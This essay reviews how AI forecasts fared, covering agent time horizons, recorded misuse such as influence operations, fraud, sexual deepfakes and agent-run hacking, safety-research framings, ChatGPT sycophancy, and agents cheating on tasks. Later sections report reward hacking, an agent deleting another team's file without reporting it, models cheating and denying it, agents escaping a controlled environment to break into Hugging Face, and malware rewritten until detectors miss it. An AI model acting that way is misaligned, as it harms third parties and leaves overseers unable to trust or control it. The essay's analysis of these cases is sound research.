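Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. That is five doublings from 50 minutes, or one every four months, and METR estimates the current pace at one every 3.6 months. The newest figure comes from a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate, but the long-run trend clearly underestimated the pace of progress.

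The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra did better in January 2026, with a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, but the original forecast now looks close. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that professional forecasters and AI researchers had mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

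These forecasts were useful for predicting what programmers would do. Anyone who expected agents to handle day-long tasks in 2026 would also have expected programmers to start requesting such tasks, and they did. The time horizon was much less useful for other kinds of work. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

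Even in technical work, test tasks are tidier than real ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its tasks have clear instructions and need little background, so they are more like work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated METR horizons with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's data about their own research work. At 80% reliability, the METR estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated some of the METR horizons from other test scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a large gap is plausible.

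People can still make heavy use of an agent with a short horizon in real work, because the horizon describes an agent working alone and most people supervise it. A programmer can divide a day's work into ten pieces, check each one and correct the agent when it goes wrong. To predict use, a forecaster also needs to know how easily people can check the work and how serious a mistake would be for them.

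### Shopping and travel agents

Forecasts of agents that shop and book trips are much older than coding agents. In 1994 the American company General Magic introduced software agents that were supposed to travel through a network and buy things such as theatre tickets for their owners. A year later BargainFinder compared the prices of music CDs across online shops, and several shops blocked it. In November 2023 Bill Gates predicted that within five years, by late 2028, people would tell an agent what they wanted and it would plan their trips and book their restaurants.

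So far, people have used AI much more to choose purchases than to make them. Only about 2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study concerned products to buy, and most of those presumably asked for advice. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, provides a better test because it includes an agent that can click and fill in forms, and so can shop. Jeremy Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent. Coursework and shopping for goods were the two largest narrow topics, but together they accounted for only 22%.

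An invented comparison shows why. Suppose an agent saves a traveller half an hour on booking a flight, which the traveller values at $10, but one time in twenty it buys the wrong ticket at a cost of $300. On average:

$10 − 0.05 × $300 = −$5

Now suppose an agent saves a programmer half an hour, worth $30, and fails one time in five. The tests reveal the failure, and undoing the change wastes $5 of the programmer's time:

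$30 − 0.2 × $5 = $29

The coding agent fails four times as often as the booking agent but is far more useful, because its failures do less harm. The traveller could check every booking before paying, as *AI 2027* predicted, but this uses up much of the time saved. For a small purchase such as a burrito, describing the order to an agent can take as long as placing it directly.

Shops may also refuse to cooperate with shopping agents, as they did with BargainFinder. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. A coding agent usually works on files that its user controls, so it seldom needs permission from a company that would prefer to deal with the customer directly.

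## 2018–2026: Feared misuse and recorded misuse

A coding agent that can repair an online shop can also help a thief break into one. Security researchers predicted misuse, meaning deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for years before the public had chat assistants. Companies then based their rules and detection systems on those predictions, so an inaccurate prediction could lead them to watch for the wrong people.

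### Three warnings

In February 2017, specialists in AI, computer security, drones and terrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to attack one another. A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described attacks they thought were already possible, or plausible within five years.

Their main argument was that AI could save attackers labor. A swindler can send the same fake message to a million people, but few will fall for it. A message written for one person works much better, but somebody has to spend hours researching that person. If software could do the research, attackers would no longer have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each of them well. They also wouldn't need to speak the victim's language.

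Brundage and colleagues illustrated three kinds of threat with short stories:

- Digital: an administrator who likes model trains sees an advertisement for a model-train sale, which an AI system chose after studying her online profile. The brochure she downloads steals her password.
- Physical: a cleaning robot joins a ministry's own robots, sweeps floors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes.
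- Political: a man complains online about corruption and orders smoke bombs for a protest. The police come for him at work because their software has flagged him as a threat.

The report calls such scenarios illustrations rather than "definitive forecasts" and gives no probabilities. Its 26 authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at a large hacking conference had expected one within a year.

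OpenAI acted on one of these fears in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text coherently for a page or more, and listed four ways people might abuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version. The digital-rights group EFF, one of whose staff had helped to write the 2018 report, criticised how OpenAI handled the release and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

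Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages and watched online forums for signs of abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people discussed misusing GPT-2 but seemed to understand little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the discussion, which had died down by May. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

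The third warning was *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford University. They expected language models to lead to more propagandists, larger covert campaigns, more persuasive messages and perhaps chatbots that would argue with people one at a time. They also thought campaigns would become harder to discover, because investigators often found fake accounts by spotting identical posts, and a model could word each post differently.

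Goldstein and colleagues worked out when a model would save a propagandist money. If running the model costs almost nothing, it pays off when:

posts a person can review in an hour ÷ posts a person can write in an hour > 1 ÷ share of the model's posts that are usable

Suppose someone can write 10 posts an hour or review 100, and one in five of the model's posts is good enough to use. An hour of reviewing then yields 20 usable posts, compared with 10 from an hour of writing, so using the model halves the cost of each post.

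The calculation is sound, but it covers only the cost of writing. If writing takes a fifth of a campaign's budget and the rest goes to accounts, websites and finding an audience, halving the cost of writing cuts the total by 10%.

| Misuse | 2018 report | GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news and posts in text | One of several political threats | First and third of four | The whole subject |
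| Fake video or audio of politicians | Second political scenario, after surveillance | Beyond what GPT-2 could do | Left out on purpose |
| Phishing and impersonation | First digital scenario | Second and fourth of four | Not covered |
| Sexual images of real people | A late aside | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Hacking | Much of one domain out of three | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Attacks with robots and drones | One domain out of three | Not mentioned | Not covered |

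These warnings were not independent. Miles Brundage, first author on the 2018 report, later joined OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, and he took part in the workshop behind the 2023 study. The three warnings agreed that propaganda was a leading danger, but this is weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached the same view.

### OpenAI's 2022 review

In March 2022, ten months before the propaganda study appeared, OpenAI published evidence that people were misusing language models in other ways. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared what the company had expected with what it had seen developers ask GPT-3 to write over two years.

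OpenAI first designed its rules for customers and its systems for detecting abuse around dangers that its own and outside research had predicted, such as misleading political content written with GPT-3 and malicious software written with Codex. It then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam that promoted dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these misuses, and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common.

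Earlier propagandists had employed people to write long false articles, so OpenAI expected abusers of GPT-3 to want long texts and capped the length of its output. It later let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot, and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. An advertisement for a fake cure takes only a few sentences, and anyone who wanted a long article could presumably have asked for it in pieces. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material were the greater danger.

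The wrong forecast also caused delays. OpenAI admits that it was slower to deal with some kinds of abuse because it had no clear policy on them. Standard tests of language models were little help because they missed some kinds of output that OpenAI had linked to misuse, such as erotic text.

The review is good evidence that OpenAI had planned for too narrow a range of abuse, but much weaker evidence about which abuse was most common, because OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds of cases involved propaganda, spam or anything else. Its detection systems were designed to detect political deception, so they probably caught an unusually large share of it. But a state propagandist would have had good reason to avoid a service that reviewed its customers' plans, while a seller of fake medicines might have applied as an ordinary advertiser.

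### Political fakes and the elections of 2024

ChatGPT and free image and voice generators removed most of these barriers. The Google study *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) classified 191 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024.

| Goal | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 26.5% | Fake audio of the British politician Keir Starmer |
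| Making money | 20.5% | AI-written guidebooks for travellers |
| Fraud | 18.1% | A video call with imitation colleagues |
| Research and testing | 14.9% | Hidden instructions that misdirect a model |
| Harassment | 6.4% | Fake nude images of schoolgirls |
| Hacking | 1.2% | Attacks tailored to a target |

On this evidence the early forecasters were right to worry about politics, though the shares count tactics rather than cases. The 191 cases contain 249 uses of a tactic, and a political campaign that combined fake accounts, fake photographs and a cloned voice would count three times. Marchal and colleagues also point out that these kinds of misuse may attract more press attention. A fake recording of a party leader is more likely to make national news than one of somebody's grandson.

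The political fakes also rarely used text, the form that OpenAI had feared in 2019. Of the 56 recorded impersonations, 49 used audio or video and only three used text. The 2018 report anticipated this better than the later warnings about text, because it had put fake video and audio of state leaders near the top of its political scenarios.

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum named AI as a reason. The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned the clone from a magician, who made it in less than half an hour.

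The Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the 2024 British, French and European Parliament elections, but no sign that AI had measurably changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 recorded uses of AI in elections and judged that half were not meant to deceive. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

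None of this measures how many votes the fakes changed. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they can recognise a cloned voice more easily than a comment written by a language model. Still, if there had been enough AI-generated content to swing elections in several countries, at least one of the three groups would probably have noticed. People did try to influence elections with AI in 2024, as was generally expected, but on a smaller scale than predicted.

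Influence operations have since become more ambitious. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). On a scale of how far campaigns spread, where 6 is the top category, OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in category 5. It was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

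Goldstein and colleagues would have recognised the aims of the Russian campaign but probably not its methods. They had described an earlier Russian operation that hired unsuspecting freelance journalists, who investigated their employer and exposed it. They thought language models would let propagandists avoid that risk. But in 2026 the Russian operators again recruited local people, who believed they worked for a genuine research centre. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but mainly to write reports to their superiors. Some claims about the campaign's success come from those reports, in which the operators had reason to exaggerate.

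Other campaigns were closer to the forecast of mass-produced comments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that generated posts and images blaming new data centres for higher electricity bills.

### Fraud and sexual images

Fraud featured fairly prominently in forecasts and later occurred. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018 that chatbots might win people's trust in long conversations and eventually pass for another person in a video chat. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the supposed chief financial officer, were fakes.

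That case is striking but unusual. Most of the fraud that companies report uses old methods and AI only makes the work faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Cambodian crime network that used AI to make its existing routines more efficient and error-free. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts from another Cambodian network, which had used ChatGPT for fake romances, fake investments and impersonation of the police (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). These networks employ people to talk to victims, and an assistant that writes fluent English or Japanese makes each worker more productive. The forecast that swindlers would no longer need to know the victim's language was more useful than the forecast of fully automatic deception.

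Nobody has a good estimate of how much money people lose to AI-assisted fraud. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages, and police rarely record whether AI was involved. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. OpenAI has an interest in that comparison, but few other estimates compare misuse with ordinary use.

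The three warnings almost completely missed sexual images, which people were already making with AI. In late 2017, users of the website Reddit began to swap the faces of actresses into pornographic videos, and the word "deepfake" comes from one of these users. Brundage and colleagues mention the videos in only one paragraph, which they added as they finished their report. They treat the videos as an early sign that people would stop believing video evidence, and do not mention the women shown in them. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron did list sexual exploitation among the harms of deepfakes in 2018.

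In 2019 the security company Deeptrace searched the web for deepfake videos and found 14,678, of which 96% were pornographic. This is the closest figure in the record of misuse to a breakdown of use by purpose. It shows that deepfakes were used mainly for sexual images, while public debate was mostly about politicians.

In the Google study these images are easy to overlook because they are divided between several goals. Harassment accounts for only 6.4% of the tactics, but people also made sexual images to sell them, or sold "undressing" services to others. Adding up sexual images of adults and children under every goal gives:

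(22 + 9) ÷ 249 = 12.4%

All the victims in the harassment cases that involved such images were female, and many were at school.

The numbers grew once the tools were built into popular products. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the assistant in the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The group's definition included images of people in swimwear, and it did not establish how many of the people shown had consented. Even if only one image in a hundred showed a real person who had not consented, that would be about 30,000 images, far more than all the election fakes researchers had collected.

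### Hacking, surveillance and weapons

Until about 2025, forecasts of AI-assisted hacking looked exaggerated. Hacking made up 1.2% of the tactics in the Google study. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used language models mostly to translate documents, look things up and correct small pieces of code.

This changed as coding agents improved. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while agents did most of the searching, breaking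 in and copying.

One Russian-speaking group spied on Ukrainian and other European governments and on makers of military drones. Its agents tested its malicious software against security products, rewriting and retesting it until none detected it. Brundage and colleagues had described almost exactly this in 2018. They noted that a public website lets anyone test a file against more than 60 security tools, and expected attackers to use AI to produce variants until one got through.

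Ordinary criminals did much the same for money. One French-speaking thief downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

In 2019 OpenAI sorted possible abusers of GPT-2 by skill and decided that the less skilled were a smaller immediate threat than it had thought. That judgement was reasonable for a model that could only continue a text, but it would be a poor guide to people with agents. Anthropic now concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that how they organise their use of AI is a better sign of how dangerous they are than their technical skill. It bases this on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between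 March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them, or 67.3%, had used Claude to write malware and other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

The 2018 warning about surveillance also partly came true. Anthropic's cases include systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent surveillance operation from China. Governments that watch their citizens mostly use their own software, so American companies' logs can contain only a small part of this surveillance.

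Physical attacks have followed the forecasts least closely. No assassin is publicly known to have used anything like the cleaning robot. Armies now fly drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack, but terrorists and criminals nearly always pilot theirs by hand. The soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, much as he might have used a search engine twenty years earlier.

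### Harm prevented, hidden or delayed

People who made the early warnings can reply that the precautions worked. Brundage and colleagues had predicted what would happen "absent the development of adequate defenses", and many people then built defences. If a warning leads people to prevent the misuse it describes, it will look like a false alarm. But a forecast with this condition is nearly impossible to refute, so each precaution needs its own evidence that it worked.

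There is little evidence that withholding GPT-2 prevented misuse. Two students at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full version. In a survey at Cornell University, people gave text from the full version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI released in August, so withholding the full version protected people from very little. Anyone has been able to download it since November 2019, and investigators have not traced any wave of false news to it. When OpenAI tested its limit on the length of GPT-3's answers, it also found little evidence that the limit reduced misuse.

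Later precautions look more useful. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against it. This is consistent with the safeguards working, though attackers may also have found older, cheaper models good enough.

A second defence is that the best covert operations are the ones nobody discovers. Solaiman and colleagues said openly in 2019 that they could not observe what states were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. How much this matters depends on how detection differs between kinds of misuse. Suppose a company reports 20 scams and 10 influence operations, having caught half of all the scams but only a tenth of the influence operations. The true numbers are:

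20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 scams

10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 influence operations

The company's report would then put the two in the wrong order. This is a fair reason not to conclude that propaganda is rare, but a weaker reason to think it has been effective, because a campaign has to reach many people to change many minds, and by then somebody has usually noticed the content, even if they can't tell who made it.

The defence that some fears were merely early works well for hacking. The 2018 report looked five years ahead, to early 2023, and the first well-documented attacks carried out mostly by AI came in 2025. That error of two or three years is small compared with those in RAND's forecast of translation and Firschein's of talking typewriters. A company that dropped its work on hacking in early 2024 because there were so few recorded cases would have stopped shortly before those attacks. The same defence may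 yet apply to political text, but not to sexual images, which were common before two of the three warnings appeared.

### Case studies and counts

Companies' threat reports are the best source on how people misuse AI, but they don't reliably show how often they do. Anthropic writes that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Half of the headings in the case list of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern covert influence operations, and most of the others concern scams. These shares don't measure how common each kind of misuse is on ChatGPT, because investigators spend months on a foreign intelligence service and perhaps a minute on a spam account, which software can ban without human review.

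Percentages from these reports need the same care. Anthropic selected its 832 accounts because they had broken its rules on hacking. Two thirds of them wrote tools for attack, but that figure doesn't measure hacking's share of all misuse or of all use.

Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI has found attackers who planned a video with ChatGPT and apparently meant to produce it with another company's model. No company has logs of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, which gives makers of sexual images good reason to work this way.

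Collections of press reports include misuse of open-weight models, but they might count an "undressing" website with 100,000 customers as one case and a single faked photograph of a politician as another. In March 2022 OpenAI said it was looking for ways to publish statistics on safety incidents that year. Its regular threat reports since then have consisted mainly of case studies, so outsiders still know much more about the kinds of people who misuse ChatGPT than about how many there are.

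## 2012–2026: The kinds of AI system that safety research planned for

Other researchers worried about AI causing harm that nobody intended, rather than about deliberate misuse. They had to imagine general-purpose systems before any existed. Some pictured people asking such a system questions, while others pictured people giving it orders or leaving it to run by itself. Each picture was in effect a forecast of how AI would be used, though few of these researchers presented it as one.

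### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people concerned about AI were picturing the wrong kind of machine. The Singularity Institute, a small charity, expected a superhuman AI to pursue some goal so effectively that nobody could stop it, and wanted to work out in advance which goal would be safe. Karnofsky thought this would probably fail, and put the chance of disaster at over 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design.

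Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool". Tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some purpose. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone. Nearly all software already worked this way, so he thought a tool should be the "default picture" of a general AI.

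Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) and reclassified the tool as a "planning Oracle". He had argued earlier that a machine could not answer hard questions without having goals, because it needs some aim to decide what information to gather and which of countless possible answers to pick.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a more practical objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. People do not really want good directions, Branwen argued. They want to arrive without having to drive. A person who approves every step also slows the work down. Suppose a job takes ten minutes, of which the AI needs five and a person spends five checking the result. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the job takes:

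5 ÷ 10 + 5 = 5.5 minutes

That is less than twice as fast as before, whereas without the check the job would take half a minute. So the better the AI becomes, the more an employer gains by removing the person. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games.

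Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to read, how long to think and which experiment to try will learn more than one that only processes what it receives.

Karnofsky's description fitted ChatGPT well for its first two years. Branwen gave no date but was right about the shift toward agents, and largely right about the reason for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that companies are building agents because their users want them. But most individuals still only chat, as the figures for Codex showed. Branwen had allowed for this, saying that legal regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow agents down.

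### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a finer classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Katja Grace summarised it for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts by itself to pursue aims that may be long-term.

Bostrom did not think it was obvious how these kinds of system ranked in safety, although an oracle sounds like the safest. Each kind could more or less do the work of the others, and an oracle that works perfectly can also give a great deal of power to whoever controls it.

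Grace also made a point about supervision that has held up well. If a person has to understand every decision a genie makes, the genie may be too slow to compete with less supervised machines, whereas a daily check would slow it down very little. Asking the genie to describe its plan first may not help much either, because a short description has to leave most things out and the genie may not predict which detail the person would object to.

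When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it was in practice what Bostrom called an oracle, a system that answers questions. Coding agents are close to what he called genies, which carry out commands. But Bostrom's readers were discussing an oracle that its makers might keep under strict physical containment, whereas OpenAI put ChatGPT on a public website.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, moved the discussion from superhuman machines to ordinary engineering. They illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

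- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish.
- Reward hacking: it earns points when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Oversight: it should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a mobile phone, but nobody has time to check its judgement on every object.
- Exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it pushes a wet mop into an electrical socket.
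- Changed surroundings: it learned habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used a cleaning robot only as an illustration, so the rarity of robot office cleaners does not count against the paper. Its remarks about which systems could do harm are a fairer test of its foresight. Amodei and colleagues expected the danger to grow with autonomy, and wrote that systems which only give recommendations have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". This was reasonable for their example, the speech recognisers of 2016, but it applies poorly to an assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult about their health and their marriages.

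The discussion of oversight contains a much better forecast. Ideally, a developer would reward the robot based on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the developer uses a quicker measure, such as whether the user seems happy at first sight. A robot trained on the quicker measure may learn to hide the mess.

### Many separate services

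The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought safety researchers had concentrated too much on single, all-purpose agents. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) instead described a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited task. Together, these services could do anything a general AI could, including developing new services. Drexler doubted that developers would get the best results by training one undifferentiated system to do everything, and gave witty conversation and skilful driving as examples of abilities better built separately.

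He was right about driving, since driverless taxis use specialized software, but he was mostly wrong about language tasks. People now use a single model for translation, tutoring, programming and comfort, and companies adapt it to particular jobs after it is built.

Drexler predicted the risks more accurately than the products. Besides dangerous agents and malicious users, he warned of "seductive" services and foresaw "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm". He also thought competition might favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

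| Imagined system | Nearest product | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (2012) and oracle (2014) | Chat assistants, from 2022 | Well at first, but few people pictured the whole public asking about private matters |
| Genie (2014) | Coding agents, from 2025 | Closely: they carry out a request over many steps, then wait |
| Sovereign (2014) | Driverless taxis | Partly: they act by themselves, but at only one job |
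| Cleaning robot (2016) | Coding agents | Wrong workplace, but similar accidents |
| Separate services (2019) | Driverless taxis, translation apps | Well for driving, badly for language |

### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the model praised absurd business plans and decisions that sounded dangerous, such as giving up medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

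OpenAI's explanation, published that week and the next, closely resembles the problem of relying on an easily collected signal. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, in which other software scores its answers. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate answers more highly when the answers agree with them, and the new score weakened the effect of the scores that had limited flattery.

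OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update after its automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI later said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. This is unusually direct evidence that a company had prepared for the wrong mix of uses. The mix matters because a flattering answer does much more damage when someone asks whether to leave a spouse than when someone wants a spreadsheet formula.

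Researchers had known about flattery for years. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra described how training might produce a "sycophant", a model that does whatever wins people's approval. In 2022, a team at Anthropic found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. The failure in 2025 was therefore mainly a failure to turn a known problem into a test that could delay a release.

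The early plans for tools and oracles were less help here, because they linked manipulation to an AI having its own purposes. Bostrom worried about an oracle that would steer people for such purposes, and Karnofsky replied that a tool has none. GPT-4o didn't need purposes of its own to flatter its users, because their thumbs-up ratings had trained it to do so.

None of the plans from 2012 to 2016 covered emotional reliance either, although Weizenbaum had warned in 1976 about people's attachment to simple programs. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote in its safety report on GPT-4o that some early testers of the voice mode spoke as if they had formed a bond with the model, and it proposed more research. The lawsuits over users in distress drew public attention over the following year.

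### Agents that cheat on their tasks

The clearest success of the early plans was predicting reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and it did, although in software rather than in office-cleaning robots like the one they used as an example.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

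| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be an accident of the test, but the gap between the first two models could be one. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so one scenario in which a model always cheated would add 4 points. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, presumably so that a shortcut was available, and everyday work may offer fewer shortcuts.

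In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but it is an equally good example of the harmful side effects that the vase illustrates.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating on hacking exercises. It did not prompt any model to cheat, and it counted an agent as cheating if the agent left the permitted area or did something the rules expressly forbade. A language model checked each agent's reasoning and actions for violations. It probably missed some, so AISI treats its figures as minimums. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder,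 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts that in the same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. Nobody had told them to break in. They were cheating to earn a score, which is almost exactly what the 2016 paper warned about.

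The paper therefore anticipated accidents with coding agents, although it did not forecast the agents themselves. It described what goes wrong when training rewards an imperfect measure of what people want, and this problem depends little on whether the product mops floors, repairs software or gives advice.

### The dispute over priorities

Critics have long complained that safety research studied imagined systems and neglected the harms of real ones. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks. In their view, the harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems now, such as exploiting workers and flooding the public with synthetic text and images. The evidence on misuse gives this complaint some support, because OpenAI first designed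 its defences against kinds of abuse that turned out to be only part of the problem.

The usual reply is that the worst harms depend on what a system can do, and that today's dominant use is a poor guide to them. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, one such conversation is enough to cause such harm. That conversation would not show up in a table of usage shares, and by the time it appeared in a record of harms, it would be too late to prepare.

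How much weight this reply deserves depends partly on how suddenly one expects AI to advance. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a single leap from toy problems to systems that transform the world. On that view, developers can learn very little from how people use today's models, and the best they can do is treat those models with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next model safe is to watch how people use the current one.

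Some arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose people hold 100 million sessions with an assistant for everyday advice, and one session in a million causes a small harm, which counts as 1 unit. Another use has only 1,000 sessions, with a 1% chance that one of them leads to a harm 100,000 times as large. The expected harm is:

Everyday advice: 100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 100 units

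Rare use: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 units

The rare use is ten times as bad, although it has one session for every 100,000 of the other. But the result depends entirely on an estimate of severity that nobody can check against experience:

| Size of the rare harm | Expected harm from the rare use | Worse use |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 units | 1,000 units | The rare one, by ten times |
| 10,000 units | 100 units | Neither |
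| 1,000 units | 10 units | Everyday advice, by ten times |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the damage from an event that has never happened. The 1% is just as uncertain, and an error in it changes the answer by the same proportion.

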